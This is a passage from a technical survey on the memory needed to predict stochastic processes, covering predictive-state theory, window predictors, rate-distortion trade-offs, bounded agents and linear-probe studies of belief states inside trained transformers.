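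Grassberger is right about observers with a starting time, but changing the definition doesn't reduce the memory needed to predict the noisy chain exactly. After $n$ reports the observer can hold only finitely many beliefs, and their entropy still grows by 0.951 bits per step. In other cases the two definitions give very different results. Löhr considers a source that picks one of two coins with different biases and tosses it for ever. After an infinite past there are two predictive states, and storing the current one takes 1 bit. But after $n$ tosses, every possible number of heads gives a different probability for the next toss. If the coins show heads a quarter and three quarters of the time, storing the exact state takes 6.8 bits after a thousand tosses and 11.8 after a million, and the number of bits keeps growing like half the logarithm of $n$. The observer is practically certain of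 the coin long before then, and the extra bits only record the exact degree of certainty.

Grassberger's more damaging objection is that Jurgens and Crutchfield confuse overlaps between the sets of beliefs with overlaps between their closures. Two sets can be interleaved so finely that their closures overlap even though the sets share no point, and then no information about the past has been lost. For a two-state, three-symbol example, Jurgens and Crutchfield report an ambiguity rate of 0.4499 bits per symbol. Grassberger computed that no two different histories of this process gave the same predictions during the first eleven steps, which would make the true ambiguity rate zero. He concludes that many of the published dimensions are wrong too.

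A check over eleven steps is strong evidence, though not proof, that no histories ever merge, since merging at the published rate should show up early. The error may not affect the dimension much in that example. The beliefs lie on a line, so the dimension cannot exceed 1, and the corrected values of Jurgens and Crutchfield are close to 1 over most of the range where the updates overlap. The value of 0.33 for the noisy chain is not in dispute, because its closures are separate as well.

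Grassberger also points out that the method of tracking beliefs is the long-known forward algorithm, and that Jurgens and Crutchfield never merge equivalent beliefs, though their definition requires it. Some processes also contain *resetting strings*, which return the observer to the initial belief whatever came before, just as a $b$ resets the clock's state. Grassberger found them in 108 of 256 simple models from earlier work. In such models the set of beliefs can be infinite and still have dimension zero.

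Grassberger instead proposes measuring how fast an approximate predictor's memory must grow as its loss in accuracy shrinks. This relates the memory needed to the quality of the predictions rather than the precision of the beliefs.

### One number can hold any history

Dimension by itself puts no limit on memory, because a single real number has room for any history. Take a sequence of 0s and 1s, start with $x=\tfrac12$, and after each symbol $o$ update

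$$x\to\frac{x+2o}{3}.$$

The history 1, 0, 1, 1 takes $x$ from $\tfrac12$ through $5/6$, $5/18$ and $41/54$ to $149/162\approx0.920$. The latest symbol $o$ was 1 if $x$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, and the previous value of $x$ was $3x-2o$. Repeating these two steps until $x=\tfrac12$ recovers the history in reverse order, 1, 1, 0, 1.

A single number with a one-line update is therefore an exact state for every process with two symbols, whatever its rank, predictive information or statistical complexity. The update is linear apart from an added constant. For a process of rank $r$, a state needs at least $r$ coordinates, counting any constant as one, to give all predictions as weighted sums of them. This encoding avoids that limit because the predictions can be any function of the state.

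A summary can have fewer coordinates than the linear dimension even without a contrived code. Suppose a source picks a coin whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tosses it forever. Its rank and predictive information are both infinite. But the numbers of heads and tosses so far are a sufficient statistic, and the next toss is heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Two coordinates are enough here because the formula divides one by the other.

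Requiring predictions to be a continuous function of the state restores part of the limit. In the encoding above, two histories that agree on their last $k$ symbols have numbers that differ by less than $3^{-k}$. For the even process, the numbers for a 0 followed by twenty 1s and a 0 followed by twenty-one 1s therefore differ by less than $3\times10^{-10}$, but the next symbol is a 1 with probability one half after the first history and with certainty after the second. No continuous function of $x$ can predict correctly for runs of every length. A linear state for the same process needs two coordinates and keeps the two cases far apart.

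Now suppose that a small change in the state changes the predictions by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A state with $m$ bounded coordinates, each known to precision $\epsilon$, takes at most about $m\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits to specify. It determines the predictions to a similar precision, and specifying them that precisely takes about $d\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits, where $d$ is the statistical complexity dimension. So $m$ must be at least $d$. This bound allows one coordinate for the noisy chain but requires at least two for the three-state processes whose dimension is close to 2, even if the predictions can be nonlinear in the state.

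Noise limits memory more directly by destroying all digits beyond a certain point, and rounding in computers has a similar effect. If a machine keeps 24 binary digits of $x$, it can recover only about the last 15 symbols, because each symbol takes up $\log_23\approx1.58$ digits. More generally, $m$ coordinates with $s$ reliable binary digits each can hold at most $ms$ bits, and any state that predicts as well as the whole past must hold at least $E$ bits.

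If a process repeats one random 20-bit word forever, storing the word takes at least three coordinates of 8 binary digits each, though a single coordinate of 24 binary digits can also store it. But a linear state for this process needs $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ coordinates.

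## Predicting with a memory limited in bits

Exact prediction of the noisy two-state chain takes unlimited memory, even though its past and future share only 0.05 bits. A predictor with a fixed number of bits of memory therefore makes some error, usually measured by the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the next symbol has distribution $p$ and the prediction is $q$, the error is $\sum_o p(o)\log_2\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$ bits, which is zero only when $q=p$.

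### The cost of keeping only a window

The simplest limited memory is a window of the last $\ell$ observations. Sharan and colleagues prove that if the past and the future share $I$ bits of information, the best predictor that sees only this window has an average error of at most $I/\ell$ bits relative to a predictor that sees the whole past and knows the process. A window of $I/\epsilon$ observations therefore gives an average error of at most $\epsilon$ bits.

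For a stationary process, the proof is short. Let $h_j$ be the uncertainty about the next symbol given the last $j$ symbols, and let $h$ be the entropy rate. The average error of a window of length $\ell$ is $h_\ell-h$, and the predictive information is the sum of all these excesses:

$$I=(h_0-h)+(h_1-h)+(h_2-h)+\cdots$$

A longer window never increases the uncertainty, so each of the first $\ell+1$ terms is at least $h_\ell-h$. Their sum is at most $I$, so $h_\ell-h\le I/(\ell+1)$.

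Sharan and colleagues use a similar argument for processes whose statistics change over time. They cut the sequence into blocks of $\ell$ symbols. By the chain rule, the mutual information between the past and a block is the sum of the mutual information between the past and each symbol, given the earlier symbols of the block. Each term is at least as large as the window predictor's error at that symbol, because the window reaches back at least to the start of the block. The errors in a block therefore add up to at most $I$. Intuitively, a symbol that the window predicts badly carries information about the distant past, and a block can carry at most $I$ bits of such information.

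An HMM with $n$ hidden states has $I\le\log_2 n$. With 1,024 states, $I$ is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 symbols gives an average error of at most 0.1 bits. This holds even if the influence of the starting state never fades, as in an HMM that cycles forever through a fixed random string of 1,024 binary symbols. The only unknown there is the current position, and the last 20 symbols nearly always identify it.

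In general, the bound cannot be improved much. One example is again a source that picks one of two similar coins and tosses it forever, with chances of heads of 0.55 and 0.45. Here $I$ is 1 bit, and a predictor without memory has an error of 0.0072 bits. The theorem guarantees that a window of 277 tosses halves this error, and about 85 are enough. If the difference between the chances of heads is ten times smaller, both window lengths grow about a hundredfold. Sharan and colleagues prove that there is a constant $c$ such that, for any $\epsilon$ below 1/4 and any large enough $n$, some HMM with $n$ states gives an average error of at least $\epsilon$ when the predictor sees only the last $c\log n/\epsilon$ observations.

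The theorem bounds the error averaged over all symbols. Suppose a source emits a random bit, then 10,000 fair coin tosses, then the first bit again, repeating forever with new bits. A predictor that sees only the last 100 symbols loses one bit in every 10,002 symbols, an average error of about 0.0001 bits per symbol. But it does no better than chance on the repeated bit, the only predictable symbol in each cycle. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error may be the wrong measure for tasks such as understanding a narrative, and suggest testing a predictor at selected moments or giving more weight to uncommon observations.

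### How much data a window needs

A window model has to learn what follows each possible window, and with $|O|$ symbols there are $|O|^\ell$ windows of length $\ell$. In the example with 1,024 states and a window of 100 binary symbols, there are about $10^{30}$ windows, although the HMM has only about a million parameters. Sharan and colleagues prove that simple counting in one long sequence works if $\ell$ is proportional to $\log n/\epsilon$ and the sequence has at least $|O|^{c\ell}$ symbols, for some constant $c$.

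They also show that practical algorithms cannot avoid this growth in general. Some HMMs with $n$ states require $|O|^{\Omega(\log n/\epsilon)}$ observations from any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $|O|$, where $\Omega$ means "at least in proportion to". The result assumes that no such algorithm can certify, for certain random systems of constraints, that no solution satisfies many more constraints than a random guess would. With unlimited computing time, on the order of $n^2+n|O|$ observations would be enough. The hard HMMs hide a parity function, which a little noise in the observations would destroy, so processes that tolerate noise may need much less data.

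For small HMMs, windows are far from the best method. In *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) show that the smallest possible worst-case error after $N$ observations is proportional to $(\log N)/N$ when the numbers of hidden states and symbols are fixed. The best earlier result, based on windows, was $1/\log N$. For a million observations, ignoring constants, the error is 0.000014 instead of 0.07.

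Their predictor starts from a compression method that works well for every HMM of a given size. It applies the method to the last symbol, the last two, the last three, up to all $N$, and averages the resulting predictions. Each shortened history adds an error from forgetting, but these errors are terms of the same sum as in the window theorem, so they total at most $I$ and average at most $I/N$. The rest of the error comes from not knowing the HMM. For a fixed HMM size, the computing time is polynomial in $N$, but the exponent grows with the square of the number of states. For larger HMMs, Han and colleagues return to windows, and prove under cryptographic assumptions that no polynomial-time method can do much better.

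They also study processes like the marks with long gaps, in which independent random intervals separate the 1s. Such a process may have infinite rank. The smallest possible worst-case error is then proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, which is much larger than the error for a small HMM but still goes to zero as $N$ grows. They know of no polynomial-time predictor that achieves it.

### A state vector instead of a window

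A PSR does not need a window, because it updates its vector from the previous vector and the newest observation. The source with two coins has rank 2, so two numbers hold everything needed to predict future tosses, however long ago the informative tosses occurred. The difficulty is storing those numbers precisely enough in a limited number of bits.

The difference between the numbers of heads and tails so far determines the belief about the coin. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.55 coin by 11/9. A predictor can keep this difference in a counter that stops at 40 and at $-40$, where the odds are about 3,000 to 1. The counter has 81 values, so it needs 6.3 bits, and its long-run average error is about 0.00001 bits. A window needs about 85 tosses, or almost 85 bits, to halve the original error of 0.0072 bits.

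How the predictor uses its bits matters. Suppose it instead rounds the belief itself to the nearest multiple of 1/64 after every toss, which takes 6 bits. Once the belief reaches 62/64, a single toss changes it by less than half a step, so rounding returns it to 62/64 every time. In roughly 4 per cent of runs, the belief gets stuck favouring the wrong coin.

Rounding does less harm when the influence of old observations fades. In the noisy two-state chain, each report shrinks a difference between two beliefs to at most 0.284 of its size. If rounding adds an error of at most $r$ at every step, the total error never exceeds $r/(1-0.284)$, or about $1.4r$. Rounding the belief to eight binary digits keeps the loss below 0.0001 bits. But old reports lose their influence so quickly in this chain that a window of recent reports also works well. Keeping just the last report takes one bit and gives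 a loss of 0.0012 bits.

### Trading bits for accuracy

*Predictive rate-distortion* is the study of how much accuracy a given number of bits can buy. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, let a memory $R$ depend on the past in any way, including at random, and choose the probabilities $P(r\mid h)$ of storing $r$ after history $h$ to maximise

$$I(R;\text{future})-\lambda\,I(\text{past};R).$$

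The first term is the predictive information that the memory keeps, and the second is what the memory costs in bits. The number $\lambda$ is the price of a bit of memory. At the optimum,

$$P(r\mid h)\;\propto\;P(r)\,\exp\!\big(-D(h,r)/\lambda\big),$$

where $D(h,r)$ is the relative entropy between the true future after $h$ and the future that $r$ stands for. Histories with similar futures therefore tend to share a memory value. The future attached to each $r$ depends in turn on which histories lead to it, so an algorithm computes the two alternately until they stop changing.

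As $\lambda$ falls to zero, each history is assigned to the single value that matches it best, and Still and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the set of predictive states. The small penalty on memory is necessary because without it every sufficient statistic, including the full history, would score equally well. They also correct for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data, which would otherwise make the method find more states than exist.

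One of their examples repeats 0011 forever. The past determines which of four positions comes next, so it shares two bits with the future, and each bit of memory gives exactly one bit of prediction, up to two. In the noisy chain, the past shares only 0.050 bits with the future. Remembering the last report takes one bit of memory and captures 0.049 of those bits, but capturing all 0.050 takes infinitely many bits of memory.

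Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, show that when predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, the average loss equals the predictive information that the memory discards. They also prove that, for a source of independent draws, a compressor working from the predictive state does as well as one working from the raw data. They warn that a state that is minimal for a fixed number of future steps may not contain enough to compute its own next value. The optimum of Still and colleagues has a similar limitation. It relies on computing each new memory from the whole past, so a program that can use only the old memory and the latest symbol may do worse.

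Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) argue in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* that grouping windows of the past can also fail to find the optimum, even for finite HMMs. They instead compute the optimum from the predictive states of the process run forwards and backwards in time.

### How the number of stored features grows

If a process has infinitely many predictive states, a finite memory has to merge some of them. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, divide the space of beliefs into cells of width $w$ and store only the cell that contains the current belief. Predictions are averages weighted by the beliefs. Two beliefs in the same cell of an $n$-state HMM therefore give distributions over futures that differ by at most $\sqrt n\,w$ in total. From this they argue that the predictive information lost, $L$, shrinks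 at least about as fast as $w$. The number of cells needed then grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac1L\right)^{D_0},$$

where $D_0$ is the *box-counting dimension* of the set of beliefs, which describes how the number of occupied cells grows as $w$ shrinks. The cost in bits grows like $D_1\log_2(1/L)$, where $D_1$ is the information dimension of the beliefs, 0.33 for the noisy chain.

When no belief comes close to certainty, the loss falls faster than this bound. The relative entropy between two distributions over futures is at most the relative entropy between the beliefs that produced them, which is proportional to the square of their difference when that difference is small. For the noisy chain, this gives $L\le6.7\,w^2$ bits, which halves both exponents. Reducing the loss a thousandfold then takes about 1.6 extra bits instead of 3.3.

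The number of windows needed also grows as a power of the inverse error, with an exponent equal to the growth rate of the number of windows divided by the rate at which their error shrinks. If the error shrinks slowly, this exponent can be very large. Even when it shrinks quickly, windows can waste memory. In the earlier source with states A, B and C, the predictive state is the number of 0s since the last 1. A counter that stops at ten has 11 values, while a window of ten symbols has 144 possible values, because two 1s never occur in a row. Both give the same predictions, with an error of about $3\times10^{-7}$ bits per symbol, because a window gives the exact count if it contains a 1, and otherwise we know only that the count is at least ten.

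Marzen and Crutchfield use the growth law to estimate how large a model a sample can support. With $N$ observations, sampling noise in the estimated loss is about $1/\sqrt N$, and a model with a smaller loss would be fitting noise. This limits the number of features to about $N^{D_0/2}$. In one of their three-state examples $D_0$ is about 1.8, so a million observations could support at most about 250,000 features, up to a constant factor. For the source with states A, B and C, the count summarises the past so compactly that the number of features should grow only like $\log N$. They confirmed this by fitting models to simulated data.

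### Memory under noise

Cells and counters depend on the stored value not changing on its own. Hardware noise or approximate arithmetic may disturb a state vector at every step, and a correction must remove the disturbance without removing any memory. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, September 2026) shows when such a correction is possible.

A model with finitely many predictive states can place their vectors far apart and move a disturbed vector back to the nearest one. If the states form a continuum, exact recovery is impossible in any finite number of dimensions, however small the disturbances are. Suppose a decoder could undo every disturbance of size up to $\epsilon$. The balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the stored vectors could not overlap, because a point in two balls would have to decode to two different states. All the vectors would then be more than $2\epsilon$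 apart. A bounded region can contain only finitely many such vectors, and countably many bounded regions cover the whole space, so there could be at most countably many states.

A predictor that started at a finite time has only countably many possible histories, so this theorem does not strictly apply to it. It could, for example, store the history as one large integer. But the integer would grow without limit. If each of the vector's $k$ coordinates must lie between $-R$ and $R$, a second result of Zhang and Xu applies to any number of states. Suppose the decoder may make an error of up to $\delta$ in the predictive state, and let $M$ be the largest number of predictive states that are all more than $2\delta$ apart. Then

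$$M\le\left(1+\frac R\epsilon\right)^k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\ge\frac{\log M}{\log(1+R/\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose a model has to remember a probability between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It must then distinguish at least 500 values, because that many fit in the interval more than 0.002 apart. If disturbances can reach a tenth of $R$, each coordinate multiplies the number of distinguishable states by at most 11. Since $11^2=121$ and $11^3=1{,}331$, the model needs at least three coordinates. Without disturbances, one would be enough.

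In an experiment on a machine with eight states and noise added at every step, moving the vector to the nearest valid state gave an error of 0.187, compared with 0.670 without correction and 0.254 for a recurrent network trained with noise. In another experiment, the memory held one continuous number. Shrinking all three coordinates of the vector at every step raised the error from 0.108 to 0.574, because it also shrank the stored number. Shrinking only the two coordinates that did not affect predictions left the error at 0.108.

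New observations can repair some of this damage. In the noisy chain, old errors fade with each report, so a disturbed belief soon recovers without a decoder. In the source with two coins, however, if a disturbance flips the stored belief after a thousand tosses, undoing it takes many hundreds more. The theorems are therefore most restrictive when the memory must retain information that arrived only once.

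### Agents with finitely many states

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a *bounded agent* as one with a finite set of internal states and a starting state. One rule computes the next state from the current state, the last action and the new observation, and another gives the probability of each action in each state. The internal state includes everything the program can change, such as learned weights. By this definition, every agent that runs on a real computer and updates its state without randomness is bounded.

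An agent with $M$ states can distinguish at most $M$ different numbers of consecutive 0s. During a long run of 0s, it must return to an earlier state within $M$ steps, and its states then repeat in a cycle for as long as the 0s continue. Abel and colleagues also use the number of states to define when an agent has finished learning. At each time, they find the smallest number of states that could reproduce all of the agent's possible future behaviour. The behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall.

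If the agent's state is not a sufficient statistic, some familiar results about optimal control no longer hold. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells, in each of which the correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. Action 2 is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and action 1 is correct in all others. The agent chooses its action using only the colour of its current cell, which is one of two colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule has a discounted return of 4.0. A rule that may change with time can achieve 10, because the agent can carry out the correct sequence of actions. In another example, where the agent has no useful observations, the best fixed rule chooses its action at random.

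A state can predict badly and still be good enough for control. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, measure a summary by its *distortion* $\Delta$. This is the largest difference, between two histories with the same summary, in the value of taking the same action and then behaving optimally. They give a learning algorithm whose long-run average reward is within $4\Delta$ of the best possible. In some environments, every rule based on the summary falls short of the best possible by at least $\Delta$, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of four. The learning time depends on the number of summaries and on how long it takes to evaluate the best rule based on them, but not on the complexity of the environment.

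Their example is a service station with one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability one half. New customers are less likely to come if any of the last twelve had a long wait. The agent's summary is a single bit that records whether a customer is present, so it omits those waits. But the optimal policy, which is always to serve fast, earns \$0.50 per step and doesn't require remembering them. In simulations, the algorithm learned that faster service brings more customers and improved its earnings, whereas two simpler learners kept using slow service. The one-bit limit applies only to the summary, since the algorithm also stores a table of estimated values and a count of visits for each summary and action.

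### Approximate information states

An *approximate information state* is a summary that comes close to being sufficient for control. For every history and action, it must satisfy two conditions, which Sinha and Mahajan take from earlier work:

1. The expected reward computed from the summary is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.
2. The distribution of the next summary, computed from the current summary, is within $\delta$ of the true one.

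Several measures of distance work for the second condition. The simplest is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

The two errors limit how much reward a planner loses if it treats the summary as the true state. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with discount factor $\gamma$, and let $e$ be the largest error in the planner's values. There are three sources of error: the immediate reward, the distribution of the next summary, and the planner's value for that summary. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

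$$e\le\epsilon+\gamma\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}+e\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon+\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The same argument applies to the true value of the planner's own policy, so the policy loses at most $2e$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, $e$ is at most 1, so the loss is at most 2 out of a maximum total reward of 10. Errors of one per cent can therefore reduce the total reward by up to a fifth of the maximum, mostly because errors in predicting the next summary affect all later rewards.

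*AURA* (2026) applies the definition to robots that have to act with a fixed amount of memory, and credits it to Subramanian and colleagues. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) and *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) use versions that need no probabilities and plan for the worst possible outcome. The second compares the set of costs and next summaries that are possible given the whole history with the set that is possible given the summary. Both papers prove that a small mismatch leads to a limited loss.

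These conditions are much stricter than the window theorem because they have to hold after every history. In the even process, if a window contains only 1s, the probability of another 1 could be either one half or one. Any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, so $\delta$ is at least 0.25 however long the window is, even though the average error shrinks exponentially. The small average error is misleading if an agent earns nearly all its reward during long blocks of 1s. If such blocks hardly affect its reward, the bound based on $\delta$ greatly overstates the loss.

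## Predictive states inside trained neural networks

A neural network that predicts the next symbol of a sequence keeps its summary of the history in its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each position. Training rewards only the next prediction, but Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that later predictions may need the whole predictive state. Their example is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. For an observer who starts at an unknown point, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either 01 or 10. But if it is a 0, the symbol after it must be a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second, so the network's activations have to differ between the two cases.

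A *recurrent* network computes its state from its previous state and the newest symbol. If that state always gives the best next prediction, it is therefore a sufficient statistic, as is any such summary with a fixed update rule. *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) proves this for both discrete and continuous observations. The argument is weaker for *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, because they can look back at earlier positions instead of relying on one stored state. Shai and colleagues offered the claim as a hypothesis to test for transformers.

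The argument also depends on what the network is trained to do. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) examined recurrent networks trained to earn rewards in POMDPs. The networks' states shared much information with the beliefs about variables that mattered for control, but the information about irrelevant variables decreased during training. Even for pure prediction, the theory describes only what an optimal predictor must distinguish. It does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes via a context-invariant mechanism* (2026) points out.

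### Fitting a linear map to known beliefs

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on an HMM whose beliefs they could calculate exactly. Their main example, *Mess3*, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The HMM then emits the symbol that matches the new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. After one A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B instead changes it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points for all histories form a fractal.

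A transformer has a *residual stream* at each position, a vector to which every layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues recorded this 64-entry vector $a$ at the last layer for every input sequence, and used least squares to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that bring $Wa+c$ closest to the true belief. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with this many free weights might fit well by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers paired each activation with the belief from some other history, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

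However, Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents the predictive state or only the next-symbol prediction. The probability of each next symbol is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state, so a network that predicts the next symbol correctly must already carry the belief in some form. A second process, *Random-Random-XOR*, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the two differ. It avoids the problem because many of an observer's 36 possible belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that distances between pairs of fitted points matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

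In this case the regression recovered the beliefs only when it could use the activations of all layers together. This makes sense because the last layer needs only the information for the next prediction, and later positions can read what they need from earlier layers. The linear form is an empirical finding, and the task does not require it. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

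### How attention constrains the update

Bayes' rule updates the belief one symbol at a time, and each update depends on the previous belief. An *attention head*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead sums vectors from all earlier positions at once, with nonnegative weights. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 to find out how attention approximates the update.

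The attention head added one vector for each earlier symbol. The vectors for the three symbols pointed towards the corners of a triangle, and their weights depended almost entirely on how long ago the symbol had occurred. If the hidden state moves to each other state with probability $x$, the weight of a symbol $n$ steps back was roughly proportional to $(1-3x)^n$. The number $1-3x$ is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and it gives the rate at which the hidden chain forgets its earlier state. Piotrowski and colleagues explain the pattern with the formula

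$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Each symbol shifts the belief by as much as it would if it were the only symbol seen.

The sum can be far from the exact belief. In one of their experiments, $x$ was 0.15 and the matching symbol had probability 0.6. During a long run of A's, the sum approaches 0.926 for the matching state, while the exact belief approaches 0.818. The sum counts every A in full, although each new A is less informative once the earlier ones have made the state likely. The next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, corrects this by reshaping the pattern of sums into the pattern of exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found the pattern of sums before this correction and the pattern of exact beliefs after it, as their theory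 predicted. The pattern of sums matched the formula best when the probability of the matching symbol was between 0.2 and 0.6.

If $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative, so the effect of a symbol changes sign with every step. A single head cannot produce negative weights, and a transformer with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less accurately. A transformer with two heads matched the theory again. One head handled even distances and the other odd distances, with their vectors pointing in opposite directions.

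### Processes that no finite HMM produces

The same test works for processes whose compact state is not a list of beliefs about hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, used three processes, each with a minimal OOM of dimension 3. The first was Mess3. The second, the *Bloch Walk*, has four symbols and can be modelled with a single quantum bit, but not with a finite HMM. The third, the *Moon process*, is one of those Fanizza and colleagues used to show that some finite-rank processes have no finite quantum model either.

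Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the state of the minimal model. The angles between pairs of fitted states matched the angles between the true ones with an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00 for transformers and for LSTMs, a common recurrent design. When they instead fitted the activations to the beliefs of a Markov model that uses only the last three symbols, the $R^2$ was between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Untrained networks gave poor fits. For the Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 passes through the training data.

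The word "quantum" describes the smallest model of the data, not how the network works. Ordinary hardware can track the state of the Bloch Walk with two real numbers, as it can for the probability clock. The networks avoid needing infinitely many hidden states. The three-symbol model is also easy to beat, because it uses only the last three symbols. A larger HMM that approximated the process well would predict nearly the same futures, and a linear map could turn its belief states into nearly the same compact state. The experiment therefore does not show that the network contains only the minimal model.

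### One state for the whole or one for each part

The ten copies of the float/reset system needed either one very large linear state or a small separate state for each copy. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form appears in a transformer.

In one experiment, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks ran side by side, and each combination of their five symbols became one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the training data indicated that a token had parts. The joint state of the five processes varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions. Keeping a separate state for each process takes only $5\times2=10$, since each state has two free coordinates. For $N$ such processes, the joint state needs $3^N-1$ dimensions and the separate states need $2N$, so ten processes would need 59,048 dimensions jointly and 20 separately.

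After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas the combined form would have needed 135. The result was similar in a transformer with a residual stream of 480 entries, more than enough for all 242 dimensions. The parts also occupied nearly separate directions, since they needed 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together.

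The factored state has fewer dimensions than the rank, the minimum for a linear PSR, because a transformer's output is not linear in its activations. The transformer's last step exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results into probabilities. Adding the scores of the five parts therefore multiplies their probabilities, as required for independent parts.

This form remains exact even if the parts influence one another, as long as the update for each token splits into a separate update for each part. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) develops the theory of splitting a predictive state into smaller ones. To test cases with no exact split, Shai and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. An observer cannot tell whether a token is genuine, so the beliefs about the parts become correlated, and keeping a separate state for each part loses information.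 The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The activations later expanded into more dimensions when $\varepsilon$ was large, but stayed close to the factored form when it was 0.2. Recurrent networks also tended towards the factored form, but less clearly as they became wider.

These experiments do not repeat the Random-Random-XOR test, because each part's state corresponds exactly to its next-symbol probabilities. They show how the network arranges the information it needs for the next prediction, but not whether it arranges information about the more distant future in the same way.

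### What a good linear fit proves

A regression can recover information that does not come from training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six symbols. Across three versions of the HMM, in which the symbols revealed less and less about the state, a linear map from the activations to the exact beliefs had an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. But an *untrained* transformer did nearly as well. In the middle version, the relative entropy between the true and fitted beliefs was 0.0246 for the trained network and 0.0247 for the untrained one. A map from the last four symbols alone had a lower relative entropy, 0.0114.

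An untrained network mixes its inputs at random without destroying them, and a regression can undo much of the mixing. This works best when a few recent symbols nearly determine the belief. In X's HMMs, the transitions alone multiply the influence of the old state by about 0.65 per step, which leaves about 17 per cent after four steps. In Mess3, 52 per cent is left after four steps, which may be one reason why untrained networks failed the test in the experiments of Riechers and colleagues. Without an untrained network as a control, a high $R^2$ is weak evidence that a network learned to track beliefs.

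A trained network may also contain the beliefs without using them. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, went back to the Mess3 transformer of Shai and colleagues and tried to change its predictions through the fitted map. They picked a target belief, changed the activations just enough for the map to give that belief, and checked whether the network then predicted the next symbol accordingly. They compared ordinary least squares with *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, and with a search for the directions that have the right effect on the output:

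| how they found the directions | error in reading the belief | error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| search by effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares map read the beliefs most accurately, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect. The cause is visible in the formula for the weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

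$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the activations}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, even a tiny covariance gives an enormous weight. More than 90 per cent of the squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$. A minute change along it is enough to alter what the map reads, and far too small to alter what the network predicts.

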